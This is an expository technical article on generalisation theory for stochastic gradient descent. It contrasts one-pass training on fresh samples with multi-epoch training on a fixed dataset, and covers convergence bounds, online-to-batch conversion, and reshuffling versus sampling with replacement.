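# Training on a fixed dataset or on fresh samples: what the difference means for generalisation theory

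## The two regimes and the vocabulary needed to compare them

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its numerical parameters step by step until it predicts well. Usually a developer collects a finite training set beforehand, and the algorithm draws every batch from that set, reusing examples as often as the run requires. Alternatively, the algorithm calls a sampler that produces new, independent examples at every step, and never reuses old ones. Generalisation is how well a trained model does on examples from outside its training data. The two regimes need different proofs about generalisation, and these often lead to different conclusions about how much data a task requires.

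A programmer may hardly notice the difference between training on a fixed dataset and training on fresh samples. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for training neural networks, the same loading routine handles both. Its documentation, PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* (2025), describes "map-style" datasets, from which the loader fetches examples by index, and "iterable-style" datasets, which yield the next example in a stream. Either way, the training loop receives a batch, computes an update and fetches the next batch, regardless of whether the same batch has come up before.

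### Losses, and two differences between them

In supervised learning, an example z is an input paired with the desired output, such as a photograph and the label "cat", or a house and its price. The theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same fixed but unknown probability distribution P. Independence means that the values of some draws don't affect the probabilities of the others. A loss function ℓ(w, z) measures how badly the model with parameters w does on example z. For classification, the loss might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For numerical predictions, half the squared error is a common choice.

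What a developer wants to be low is the population loss, the expected loss on a new example:

F(w) = E[ℓ(w, z)], with z drawn from P.

With the 0-or-1 loss this is simply the probability that the model gets a new example wrong. Nobody can compute F exactly, because nobody knows P. What anyone can compute is the empirical loss, the average over the n examples z₁, …, zₙ of a training set S:

F_S(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(w, z₁) + … + ℓ(w, zₙ)].

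A model with the lowest possible empirical loss on S is an empirical risk minimiser, or ERM ("risk" is an older word for expected or average loss).

For a trained model ŵ, the generalisation gap is F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ), the amount by which the model does worse on new examples than on its training set. The excess risk is F(ŵ) minus the lowest population loss that any model in the class attains. Textbooks sometimes use one name for both, which is confusing because a model chosen without looking at the data has an expected gap of zero even if its excess risk is large. Sample complexity is the number of distinct examples a method needs to bring the excess risk below a chosen level.

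Theorems about training usually assume something about the shape of the loss as a function of w. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. It is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance that w moves, and smooth if its slope changes by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. Half the squared error, (w − z)²/2, is convex and smooth, but it is Lipschitz only when w stays within a bounded range. The absolute error |w − z| is convex and Lipschitz, but it is not smooth because it has a kink at w = z.

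### Four ways to feed stochastic gradient descent

The gradient ∇ℓ(w, z) lists the slope of the loss in each parameter, and moving w a little way against it lowers the loss on z. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes such a move over and over, with one example at a time:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ₋₁, zₜ),

where ηₜ is the step size. In practice people usually average the gradient over a small batch of examples, a minibatch, which makes each step less noisy. It does not make the data go further: as *Passive Learning with Target Risk* (2013) points out, minibatches leave unchanged the number of draws that SGD needs in order to reach a given accuracy. An epoch is one complete pass over the training set.

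The update rule is silent on where zₜ comes from. Four answers recur in the literature:

- A fresh-sample oracle returns a new independent draw from P at every call.
- One-pass SGD takes a fixed set of n examples, in random order, uses each of them once and stops.
- With-replacement sampling picks uniformly from the whole fixed set at each step, so an example can recur before others have had a turn.
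- Random reshuffling goes through the whole fixed set in every epoch, each time in a new random order.

The fresh-sample oracle is the oldest of these. SGD descends from a procedure that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951 for solving an equation using only noisy measurements of the function in it. They assumed a new independent measurement at every step. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, still presents the fresh-sample version first and gives SGD on finite data as a separate algorithm with the same update.

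"Multi-pass SGD" covers any scheme that goes through the set more than once. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, include the single-shuffle variant, which draws one random order and uses it in every epoch. They treat with-replacement sampling separately, since it has no passes in the strict sense. Once the set is fixed, each pick is independent of all earlier picks.

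Sample complexity counts distinct examples, and a dataset may contain fewer of these than its size suggests. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. Both sets have the same empirical minimiser, and SGD with random sampling performs the same computations on either, since it picks each distinct example with the same probability. They use the example to show that SGD wastes less computation on redundant data than methods that process the whole set at every step. It also shows that a single pass over the larger set can count statistically as reuse, because it uses each example in the smaller set ten times.

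### Why one shuffled pass counts as fresh data

Suppose z₁, …, zₙ are independent draws from P, shuffled without regard to their values. For every ordering, the probability of reading off the values a₁, …, aₙ is the same product, P(a₁) · P(a₂) · … · P(aₙ), so averaging over the orderings leaves it unchanged. The shuffled list therefore has the same distribution as n successive calls to the oracle. SGD computes its final model from only the starting point and the list, so the final model has the same distribution whether SGD makes one pass over the fixed set or trains on n fresh samples.

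The argument holds only if the shuffle ignores the contents of the examples (sorting the photographs by label would break it) and the set consists of independent draws. A statement about population loss averages over which set the developer happened to collect as well as over its order. Without knowledge of the set, the examples already used give no information about the next one, even though someone who knew the set could predict the last example of the pass from the other n − 1.

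This matters because of what SGD's gradient estimates. For a model w that somebody fixes in advance, the average of ∇ℓ(w, z) over draws from P equals ∇F(w), under mild conditions that allow the derivative and the average to trade places. The model in the middle of a run is not fixed in advance, though. It is random, and it depends on every earlier draw. What the proofs require is the conditional statement

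E[∇ℓ(wₜ₋₁, zₜ) | everything up to step t − 1] = ∇F(wₜ₋₁),

that is, the gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient at the current model. Weissmann remarks that this step is intuitive but not trivial, and proves a lemma to justify it. One may average over the new draw first and put in the random model afterwards, provided that the new draw is independent of the past.

An oracle always satisfies that condition, but a shuffled set satisfies it for only n steps. At step n + 1, the next example has already influenced the model, so the condition fails. For this reason, Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, allows only a single pass over the data for minimising the expected loss, but any number of passes for minimising the empirical loss. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal likewise analyse sampling without replacement only until the set runs out. *Why Does Multi-Epoch Training Help?*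 (2021) therefore uses the standard argument for the first epoch and a separate one for later epochs.

| Source of the next example | Distinct examples after T steps | Loss whose gradient SGD estimates without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh-sample oracle | T | population loss, at every step |
| One pass over a shuffled set | T, up to the end of the run at n | population loss, at every step |
| With-replacement sampling | at most n | empirical loss, at every step |
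| Random reshuffling | at most n | population loss in the first epoch; afterwards, in general, neither |

The entry in the last row is "neither" because an example, once used, cannot be drawn again until the next epoch. So from the second epoch on, the sampled gradient is an unbiased estimate of the empirical loss gradient only at the first step of each epoch. This affects the convergence rate, which differs between shuffled and independent sampling.

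### A worked example: estimating a mean

Take about the simplest learning problem there is, estimating the mean μ of a distribution with variance 1. The model is a single number w and the loss is (w − z)²/2, with gradient w − z. The population loss works out as F(w) = (w − μ)²/2 + 1/2, so its lowest value is 1/2 and the excess risk is half the squared error (w − μ)². Run SGD with step size 1/t:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − (1/t)(wₜ₋₁ − zₜ) = ((t − 1)/t) · wₜ₋₁ + (1/t) · zₜ.

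The first step gives w₁ = z₁, the second gives w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/2, and by induction wₜ is the plain average of the t examples processed so far.

On a fresh stream, the model after 1,000 steps is the average of 1,000 independent draws. Its expected squared error is 1/1,000, or 0.001.

If SGD instead runs for ten epochs on a fixed set of 100 points, it also takes 1,000 steps. Each point enters the average exactly ten times, so the model ends at the mean of the 100 points, regardless of how they are shuffled. Its expected squared error is 0.01, ten times that of the fresh stream for the same amount of computation. SGD already reaches this value at step 100. Each later epoch moves the model slightly and returns it to the sample mean, so further epochs don't reduce the expected error. Sampling with replacement does not land exactly on the sample mean, and its expected squared error after 1,000 steps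 is slightly higher, at 0.01099.

The bias is visible at step 101, when the model is at the sample mean. The sample mean typically misses μ by about 0.1, so the population gradient there is about 0.1 in size and would move the model towards μ. The gradient SGD computes is the sample mean minus a randomly chosen one of the 100 points, which averages to exactly zero, so the fixed set provides no further information about the direction of μ.

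The sample mean is also the ERM for this problem. Its expected empirical loss is 0.495 and its expected population loss is 0.505, so its expected generalisation gap is 0.01, twice its expected excess risk of 0.005.

Later epochs can still help when the step size is less well suited to the problem than 1/t, with which a single pass already finds the empirical minimiser. Suppose that μ is 5, that SGD starts at 0, and that the step size is a constant 0.001. The model reaches about 0.48 on average after one epoch over the 100 points, and about 3.16 after ten epochs. A fresh stream of 1,000 points would also bring it to 3.16 on average. Progress here is limited by the number of steps rather than the number of examples, so reusing old examples works nearly as well as drawing new ones.

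### Where each regime occurs

Small curated datasets are heavily reused because labels cost money. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* cites a standard example from image recognition, the training of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. The run lasts 90 epochs and makes 450,000 updates with minibatches of 256 images. The same number of updates on fresh samples would have required about 115 million labelled photographs.

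Developers of large language models have mostly made about one pass through their text corpora in training, though a shortage of good text gives them a reason to repeat it. If the run ends before the corpus does, the theory of fresh samples is the natural one to apply, although web text contains many copied passages. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal similarly note that when SGD samples at random from a fixed dataset that is large compared with the number of steps so far, it behaves in practically the same way whether judged by empirical or population loss.

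Simulators come closest to a true oracle. A physics engine or a program that generates arithmetic problems can produce new examples for as long as someone pays for the computation. Even then, the stream may contain repeats. PyTorch gives each parallel worker process its own copy of a streamed dataset, and according to PyTorch's documentation, the workers will often return duplicate examples unless the programmer configures each copy differently.

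## Why fresh samples need no separate generalisation bound

When a model is trained on a fixed dataset, its empirical loss can fall without its population loss falling too, so we need a generalisation bound to relate the two. With fresh samples, every gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss F. The algorithm is therefore already minimising F, and a theorem about how fast it does so applies to performance on new examples without a separate generalisation bound.

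### From root-finding to gradient steps

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the level x at which the average response to an experiment equals a chosen value α. One of their applications was to find the dose at which a given share of subjects would respond, when each test reveals only whether one subject responded. Their rule is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + aₜ(α − yₜ),

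where yₜ is the response observed at level xₜ (here 1 or 0) and the step sizes aₜ shrink like 1/t. A response lowers the next dose and a non-response raises it. If the average response is the slope of F and α is zero, the rule is SGD. Robbins and Monro proved that the expected squared distance to the solution tends to zero, but they gave no rate and made no claim of efficiency.

Later work showed that if F is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola, step sizes proportional to 1/t reduce the excess risk in proportion to 1/t. However, convergence can be much slower if the constant of proportionality in the step size is too small. *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming* (Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of minimising x²/10 without noise, starting from x = 1. With a step size of 1/t,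 x is still more than 0.01 from the minimum after a billion steps, while a step size of 5/t reaches it in one.

They trace the remedy to Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin, who developed it in the late 1970s and in a 1983 book. The method is to take longer steps and return the average of the models visited along the way. Longer steps make the path noisier, but averaging removes much of the noise.

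### The one-pass bound, step by step

Suppose the allowed models form a convex set of diameter D, and the loss on every example is convex and G-Lipschitz in w, so that no gradient is longer than G. Let w* be the allowed model with the lowest population loss. SGD starts at some w₀ in the set and uses a constant step size η. If a step leaves the set, SGD moves to the nearest allowed model, which never increases the distance to w*.

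Write gₜ for the gradient ∇ℓ(wₜ₋₁, zₜ), and ⟨a, b⟩ for the inner product of two vectors, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Expanding the squared distance to w* after one step gives

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ₋₁ − w*‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, wₜ₋₁ − w*⟩ + η²G².

Now take expectations. The middle term contains the gradient on a single example, and the proof needs the population gradient there instead:

E⟨gₜ, wₜ₋₁ − w*⟩ = E⟨∇F(wₜ₋₁), wₜ₋₁ − w*⟩  (because zₜ is independent of wₜ₋₁).

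This is the only line of the proof that uses the independence of the next example. Convexity then turns the slope into a difference in loss, since ⟨∇F(w), w − w*⟩ is at least F(w) − F(w*). Rearranging,

2η · E[F(wₜ₋₁) − F(w*)] ≤ E‖wₜ₋₁ − w*‖² − E‖wₜ − w*‖² + η²G².

When one adds up these inequalities for t = 1 to n, each distance cancels against the same distance in the next line. Only the first and the last remain, and their difference is at most D². Dividing by 2ηn gives a bound on the average excess risk of w₀, …, wₙ₋₁:

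average of E[F(wₜ₋₁) − F(w*)] ≤ D²/(2ηn) + ηG²/2.

Finally, let w̄ be the average of these n models. By convexity, F(w̄) is at most the average of their losses, so the same bound holds for w̄. The first term of the bound comes from starting far from w*, and the second comes from noisy steps. When η = D/(G√n), both terms equal DG/(2√n), so the expected excess risk of w̄ is at most DG/√n.

With D = G = 1, reaching an excess risk of 0.05 therefore takes 400 examples and a step size of 0.05, and reaching 0.01 takes 10,000 examples. A step size ten times too large or too small makes the bound about five times worse, which is a small loss compared with the billion wasted steps above.

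The proof does not use the empirical loss. In a second epoch the marked line can fail, because the model has already trained on the examples. Sampling with replacement from a fixed dataset satisfies the line only with the empirical loss F_S in place of the population loss F, so the developer again needs a generalisation bound.

The number of parameters does not appear in DG/√n, though it can enter through D and G. For example, if each of d weights can range from −1 to 1, the set of allowed weights has diameter 2√d. A suitable change of geometry sometimes reduces this dependence on d. When the parameters are non-negative weights that sum to one, Nemirovski and colleagues replace the ordinary gradient step with a multiplicative update, a form of mirror descent. The bound then depends on the gradient's largest entry instead of its length, but gains a factor of √(ln d). Since the length can be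 √d times the largest entry, the new bound can be much smaller.

Without further assumptions on the loss, no method can improve on the 1/√n rate by more than a constant factor, even if it makes repeated passes over the n stored examples. On the hardest problems of this class, reusing examples therefore improves on a single pass by at most a constant factor.

### Comparison with minimising a sample average

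Researchers in stochastic programming, the study of optimisation under uncertainty, have their own names for the two approaches. Stochastic approximation takes one gradient step per fresh draw. Sample average approximation collects N draws and then minimises their average loss with any suitable solver, so its result is an ERM. Nemirovski and colleagues compared the number of draws that theorems require for an excess risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to constant factors, these are

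- (D²G²/ε²) · ln²(1/δ) for stochastic approximation, and
- (D²G²/ε²) · [ln(1/δ) + d · ln(DG/ε)] for the sample average.

For D = G = 1, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 parameters, the factor that follows D²G²/ε² is about 21 in the first theorem and 3,000 in the second. The term with d arises because the second theorem has to control the empirical loss at every allowed model at once. Both figures come from upper bounds, so they don't prove that an ERM needs more data. However, Vansover-Hager and colleagues recount that on some convex problems, methods that fit the training set overfit unless its size grows with the dimension.

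Nemirovski and colleagues also ran both approaches on three kinds of problem and scored the solutions on 10,000 separate draws. These are the results for the largest instance of each, with 4,000 draws and mirror descent as the one-pass method:

| Problem | One-pass score | One-pass time | Sample-average score | Sample-average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, 5,000 variables (lower is better) | −5.5935 | 49 s | −5.5967 | 1,283 s |
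| Network flow, 5,000 links (higher is better) | 0.1334 | 56 s | 0.1293 | 1,885 s |
| Telecom planning, 89 links (lower is better) | 9.9151 | 23 s | 9.8773 | 849 s |

The sample average gave slightly better solutions on two of the problems and a slightly worse one on the third, but took 26 to 37 times as long. The comparison somewhat favours the one-pass method, because each of its runs produced about a dozen candidate solutions, and Nemirovski and colleagues chose among them using extra draws that are not counted in the 4,000 or in the running time.

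### Online-to-batch conversion

The proof above is specific to gradient steps. A more general route, online-to-batch conversion, works for any algorithm that updates its model after each example. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, developed it from the theory of online learning. In that theory, examples arrive one at a time. The current model wₜ₋₁ incurs the loss ℓ(wₜ₋₁, zₜ) on the new example, and only then does the algorithm update it. The regret after n examples is the total loss incurred, minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

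Rₙ = [ℓ(w₀, z₁) + … + ℓ(wₙ₋₁, zₙ)] − min over w of [ℓ(w, z₁) + … + ℓ(w, zₙ)].

Regret bounds need no probabilistic assumptions. If we replace the expected losses in the one-pass proof with the individual losses, the proof no longer needs independence, and Rₙ ≤ DG√n holds for every sequence of examples, even one that an adversary picks.

Probability enters only in the conversion. Suppose that the examples are independent draws from P. Given the first t − 1 of them, the model wₜ₋₁ is fixed and zₜ is still random, so the expected value of ℓ(wₜ₋₁, zₜ) is exactly F(wₜ₋₁). The difference between the two is like a gambler's winnings in one round of a fair game, with an expected value of zero whatever happened before. The running total of such differences is called a martingale, and if each difference is bounded, the total is unlikely to stray far from zero. In the conference version of 2001, Cesa-Bianchi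 and colleagues used this to prove that, for any online algorithm and any loss between 0 and L, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average of F(wₜ₋₁) ≤ average of ℓ(wₜ₋₁, zₜ) + L · √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

Suppose a classifier sees 10,000 examples and mislabels 12% of them as they arrive. With δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.024, so with 95% confidence the models in the run have an average error below 14.5% on new examples. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters.

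If the loss is convex, the risk of the averaged model w̄ is at most the average risk of the individual models. The best model in hindsight has a total loss no higher than that of w*, so the expected excess risk of w̄ is at most the expected regret per sample, E[Rₙ]/n. For SGD this bound is again DG/√n.

The algorithm has to record each loss before the update, because a single gradient step on a point is enough to make the loss there a biased estimate of the population loss. In the earlier example of estimating a mean with step size 1/t, the second update lowers the expected loss on the new point from 1 to 0.25, but lowers the population loss only from 1 to 0.75.

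For a non-convex loss, averaging the parameters may produce a bad model, but the best model in the run has a population loss no higher than the run's average. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues find a model nearly as good as the best by scoring each one on the part of the stream that arrived after it, with a penalty that grows as that part gets shorter. This needs no separate validation set, but it does require keeping the earlier models or recreating them. *Improved risk tail bounds for on-line algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, 2005) later sharpened the bounds for models selected from a run. Neither analysis relies on uniform convergence, the property that empirical and population loss are close for all models in the class at once.

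### Reading the training curve of a single epoch

Single-pass pretraining is still the usual kind for language models, according to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026). In a single-pass run, the training loop normally computes the loss on each batch just before using that batch to update the model. If the batches are independent draws, each point on the training curve is therefore a noisy but unbiased estimate of the current model's population loss, which is the same quantity a held-out set from the same source would measure.

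Developers usually smooth these noisy readings, which introduces a lag. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), which compares training runs of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 1B, plots a moving average over the past 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This average includes the losses of earlier versions of the model, so while the loss is falling, it overstates the current loss. The curve also measures performance only on the kind of text in the stream. For other kinds, the paper uses three separate out-of-distribution losses. If the developer changes the mixture of text partway through, the curve starts to measure loss on the new mixture, and a drop may not mean that the model has improved.

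The equivalence with test loss no longer holds when a model is re-scored on batches it has already trained on. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, trained language models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters and then scored the final model on its training batches in their original order. The final model did better on batches from certain stages of training, whereas equal retention of all the data would have produced a flat curve. On early batches that it had largely forgotten, it did about as well as on unseen text. In one run of a 610-million-parameter model, the step size dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The ordinary training loss kept falling after the drop, but the re-scored loss was lowest for batches from before the drop and higher for those after it. Even in a single epoch,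 a final model's average loss on its own corpus can therefore be lower than its population loss.

### Limits of the argument

The one-pass proof uses convexity twice, to relate the gradient to the excess risk and to justify averaging the models. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so neither step applies to them. The gradients are still unbiased and the training curve is still a test curve, but a network may get stuck at a poor model even with unlimited fresh data. The training curve would then correctly show a high population loss. The number of fresh samples SGD needs to make progress can depend heavily on the function it has to learn. For one well-studied family of problems, this number depends on the information exponent.

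The proof also does not cover the loss on the training set. Vansover-Hager and colleagues show that one-pass SGD can end with a low population loss and a high empirical loss, which makes the generalisation gap large and negative.

Another drawback is that slow optimisation uses up data, because every step needs a new example. With D = G = 1 and a step size of 0.005, a tenth of the best value for 400 examples, the bound after 400 steps is about 0.25. Reaching 0.05 at that step size would take about 2,100 fresh examples, whereas 400 are enough at the best step size. Someone with a fixed set could keep training on the same 400, but would then need another kind of proof, such as one based on algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model's loss depends on any single example.

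### When one pass is as accurate as the empirical minimiser

*Competing with the Empirical Risk Minimizer in a Single Pass* (Frostig, Ge and colleagues, 2014) gives conditions under which one pass does almost as well as the ERM, even though it uses each example only once. By a classical result in statistics, the expected excess risk of the ERM on sufficiently regular problems approaches σ²/N as the number of examples N grows. Here σ² measures how noisy the gradients are at w*, with more weight on directions in which F is flat. The aim is for one pass to match this rate, including the constant σ².

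SGD with averaging was already known to do so in the limit, from work by Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky in 1992, but outside least squares nobody had established how many examples it takes. Frostig and colleagues used a different algorithm, streaming SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient), which works in stages. At the start of a stage, it takes the current model as an anchor v and averages the gradient at v over a large batch of fresh examples, giving an estimate ĝ. It then makes a series of steps, each with a new example z, in the direction opposite to

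∇ℓ(w, z) − ∇ℓ(v, z) + ĝ.

When w is near v, the first two terms nearly cancel, so a single example adds little noise. Each stage computes ĝ from a batch b times as large as the previous one, and most of the data goes into making these averages precise.

The guarantee requires smooth losses, a strongly convex F, and a sample size well above the condition number κ, the ratio of the greatest curvature of the individual losses to the least curvature of F. For least squares it reads

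excess risk ≤ ( (1 + 4/b) · σ/√N + √(initial excess risk / (N/κ)ᵖ) )²,

where the user chooses b and p. With a large b, the first term approaches the ERM's own rate, and with a large p, the effect of a bad starting point fades very quickly. There is a similar result for regularised logistic regression. The proof works with the population loss throughout and needs no generalisation argument about the ERM. By contrast, Frostig and colleagues point out that computing the ERM accurately with the fast solvers of the time would take at least about log N passes, and a new generalisation analysis on top.

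This bound again depends on the number of parameters, d. For squared error and data that follow a linear model, σ² equals d times the noise variance, so the excess risk is about d/N when that variance is 1. This bound and the dimension-free DG/√n can both hold. With DG = 1, the new bound is smaller once N exceeds d².

The theorem also applies only when N is at least b^(p² + 6p) · κ. Even at the smallest permitted values, b = 3 and p = 2, this threshold is about 43 million times the condition number κ, and the leading term is still more than five times the ERM's rate. A larger b brings the leading term closer to that rate but raises the threshold further. Frostig and colleagues note that they did not try to optimise the constants.

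## Sampling with and without replacement from a fixed set

With a fixed training set, SGD can sample examples with replacement or go through them in shuffled order. The choice affects how fast SGD lowers the empirical loss and can affect how well the trained model does on new examples. Most theorems about this choice cover only the speed of fitting. They take the n training examples as given and assume no distribution behind them, so any conclusion about population loss needs a further argument.

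### The variance of a batch

Suppose the training examples are n numbers, and let σ² be their average squared distance from the dataset mean. (The entries of the gradients at a given model behave in the same way.) The mean of b draws with replacement has variance σ²/b around the dataset mean. Draws without replacement are negatively correlated, because a high first draw leaves slightly lower numbers behind. Their covariance c follows from the fact that all n draws together always have the same sum, which therefore has variance zero:

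0 = nσ² + n(n − 1)c, so c = −σ²/(n − 1).

Adding up b variances and b(b − 1) covariances, and dividing by b², gives

variance of the batch mean = (σ²/b) · (n − b)/(n − 1).

With 100 examples, this variance is 9% lower than with replacement for a batch of 10, about 50% lower for a batch of 50, and zero for a batch of 100.

The negative correlation exists only when we condition on the dataset. Suppose the numbers are independent draws from a distribution with variance 1. Averaged over possible datasets, the covariance c is −1/n. But two draws from the same dataset also share its mean, which has variance 1/n across datasets and so adds 1/n to their covariance. The two effects cancel exactly because a shuffled batch is equivalent to fresh draws from P. Draws with replacement don't have the negative term, so their covariance is +1/n, which reflects the 1/n chance that both draws are the same example.

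This also affects performance on new data. The average of T draws with replacement from n examples estimates the true mean with an expected squared error of 1/T + (T − 1)/(Tn). For 100 draws from 100 examples, that is 0.0199, against 0.01 for one shuffled pass. In the earlier example of estimating a mean by SGD, sampling with replacement therefore nearly doubles the excess risk at step 100.

### How much of the dataset the draws reach

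In n draws with replacement from a dataset of n examples, the probability of never drawing a given example is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 0.37. So n draws cover only about 63% of the dataset, and 3n draws still miss about 5% of it. When k examples remain unseen, the next draw is one of them with probability k/n, so the average wait for a new example is n/k draws, which is longest for the last few. Seeing every example therefore takes n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) draws on average, or roughly n ln n + 0.58n. For the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, this is about 18.7 million draws, or nearly 15 epochs.

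The two schemes hardly differ in very short runs. By the birthday paradox, a repeat becomes more likely than not under sampling with replacement only after about 1.2√n draws, or about 1,300 for ImageNet. Shamir (2016), in *Without-Replacement Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Methods*, points out that the two schemes are statistically indistinguishable in runs much shorter than √n steps, so a guarantee for one carries over to the other.

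### Why reshuffling breaks the standard proof

The one-pass proof covers sampling with replacement once F_S takes the place of F. It does not cover random reshuffling, where the next example can only be one that SGD has not yet used in the current epoch. Shamir gives an exact formula for the resulting bias. If SGD has used t − 1 examples so far in the epoch and w is the current model, then on average over the random orders

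When we sample without replacement from a fixed set S of n examples, the average loss F_S(w) over the whole set can differ from the expected loss of w on the next example. At step t, after t − 1 examples have been used, the difference is F_S(w) − (expected loss of w on the next example) = ((t − 1)/n) · (average loss on used examples − average loss on unused ones).

The right-hand side is usually negative, since SGD has just trained on the used examples and not on the others.

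A dataset of two points, −1 and +1, shows why a biased gradient can still be useful. Suppose SGD estimates the mean, starting from the correct value of 0 with a step size of 0.1, and draws +1 first. The estimate moves to 0.1. Without replacement, the next point must be −1, and its gradient is 1.1, although the gradient of the empirical loss is only 0.1. This biased step almost undoes the previous one, and the epoch ends at −0.01. With replacement, SGD draws the same point twice half of the time and ends at 0.19 or −0.19. Its root-mean-square distance from the minimum after two steps is 0.13, compared with 0.01 without replacement.

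Proofs for reshuffling usually follow the model from the start of one epoch to the start of the next. If SGD evaluated all n gradients at the point x where the epoch began, they would add up to n∇F_S(x) in any order, and the epoch would be one step of gradient descent with step size nη. But the model moves during the epoch, so each gradient is evaluated at a slightly different point, and the proof has to bound the accumulated difference.

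Li (2026), in *Centered Permutation Prefixes for SGD with Random Reshuffling*, splits the sum of the first m gradients into m times the average gradient and a random remainder. By the finite-population formula, the remainder has variance V · m(n − m)/(n − 1), where V is the variance of a single gradient, so it is zero at the start and end of the epoch. Over the whole epoch these variances add up to n(n + 1)V/6, which is of order n², while a cruder bound that ignores the cancellation gives order n³.

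The drawback of this approach is that nη has to be small, not just η. Let L be the greatest curvature of the loss on any example and μ the least curvature of F_S. Li's main rates hold only after at least 128(L/μ)² ln T epochs, where T is the total number of steps. With 1,000 examples and L/μ = 10, that is about 250,000 epochs. Another theorem in the same paper removes this requirement for convex losses by shrinking the step size during the run, but it assumes the models stay within a bounded region.

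### Convergence rates and ill-conditioned problems

Let K be the number of epochs, so that T = nK. The table gives the order of the excess empirical loss, which is F_S at the trained model minus the minimum of F_S, when the loss on each example is smooth and F_S is strongly convex. It omits logarithms and all constants that depend on the problem.

| Sampling | Further assumption on F_S | Excess empirical loss |
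|---|---|---|
| With replacement | none | 1/T |
| Random reshuffling | none | n/T², which equals 1/(nK²) |
| Random reshuffling | its curvature changes gradually (true of any quadratic) | 1/T² + n²/T³ |

For constant step sizes, researchers have found problems on which reshuffling does no better than the rates in the table. Reshuffling may need more than two epochs to beat sampling with replacement, even though its rate, n/T², is smaller than 1/T by a factor of K. The rates omit constants that include the condition number κ, here the greatest curvature of F_S divided by the least, and κ is large on many practical problems.

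Safran and Shamir (2021), in *Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems*, worked out this dependence for a class of simple quadratic losses. With replacement, the excess empirical loss is at most of order G²/(μT), up to logarithms, where G bounds the gradients. With reshuffling, on the hardest problems in the class, it is at least of order

(G²/(μT)) · min{1, κ/(nK) + κ²/K²}.

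The second factor stays at 1 until the number of epochs exceeds κ, so until then reshuffling brings no significant gain in the worst case.

The reason is that a single step size has to work in both a flat and a steep direction. In the flat direction, where the curvature is μ, SGD needs a step size of at least about 1/(μnK) to get near the minimum by the end of the run. In the steep direction, half of the examples move the model one way and half the other. These movements cancel over an epoch only if the effect of the early examples has not faded by the end of it, which requires a step size below about 1/(κμn). Both conditions can hold only if K is larger than κ. With only one parameter this conflict does not arise, and reshuffling does better, as it did on the two-point dataset.

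Safran and Shamir also ran SGD on their constructions, with 500 examples and a condition number of 200. They averaged 100 runs for each of several lengths between 40 and 2,000 epochs. Up to 300 epochs, the results with and without replacement overlapped considerably. By the time reshuffling had a clear advantage, the remaining error was below 0.00001. Until about 1,000 epochs, drawing a new order in every epoch was not significantly better than keeping the initial order.

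For runs of more than κ epochs, full gradient descent is also a better option, since its error falls like exp(−K/κ). The lower bounds assume a constant step size and apply only to the last model of the run. They also rely on the curvature taking two very different values, and Safran and Shamir expect reshuffling to help sooner when the curvature is similar in most directions.

### The Recht–Ré conjecture

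Comparing worst cases doesn't show whether reshuffling is better on each individual problem. In 2012, Benjamin Recht and Christopher Ré tried to reduce that question to an inequality about matrices. Their main example was the Kaczmarz algorithm, which solves a system of linear equations by picking one equation at a time and moving to the nearest point that satisfies it. Each step multiplies the error vector by a matrix that depends only on the chosen equation. After m steps, the initial error has been multiplied by a product of m matrices, and the sampling scheme determines which products can occur.

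If the matrices are just numbers, the comparison is easy. Suppose one equation multiplies the error by 0.5 and another by 0.9. Two draws with replacement multiply it on average by 0.7² = 0.49. Using each equation once multiplies it by 0.45. This is a case of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Recht and Ré conjectured that it extends to all symmetric positive semidefinite matrices A₁, …, Aₙ and all m ≤ n:

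‖average of all products of m matrices‖ ≥ ‖average of the products of m different matrices‖,

where the norm is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. The difficulty is that AB and BA generally differ, so the proof for numbers fails.

Recht and Ré proved the inequality for two matrices and showed that it holds with high probability for certain random matrices. *A note on the matrix arithmetic-geometric mean inequality* (Zhang, 2014) proved it for three matrices. Extensive simulations found no counterexample. *Recht-Ré Noncommutative Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Conjecture is False* (Lai and Lim, 2020) proved the inequality for products of two or three matrices from a set of any size, but disproved it for products of five matrices from a set of five.

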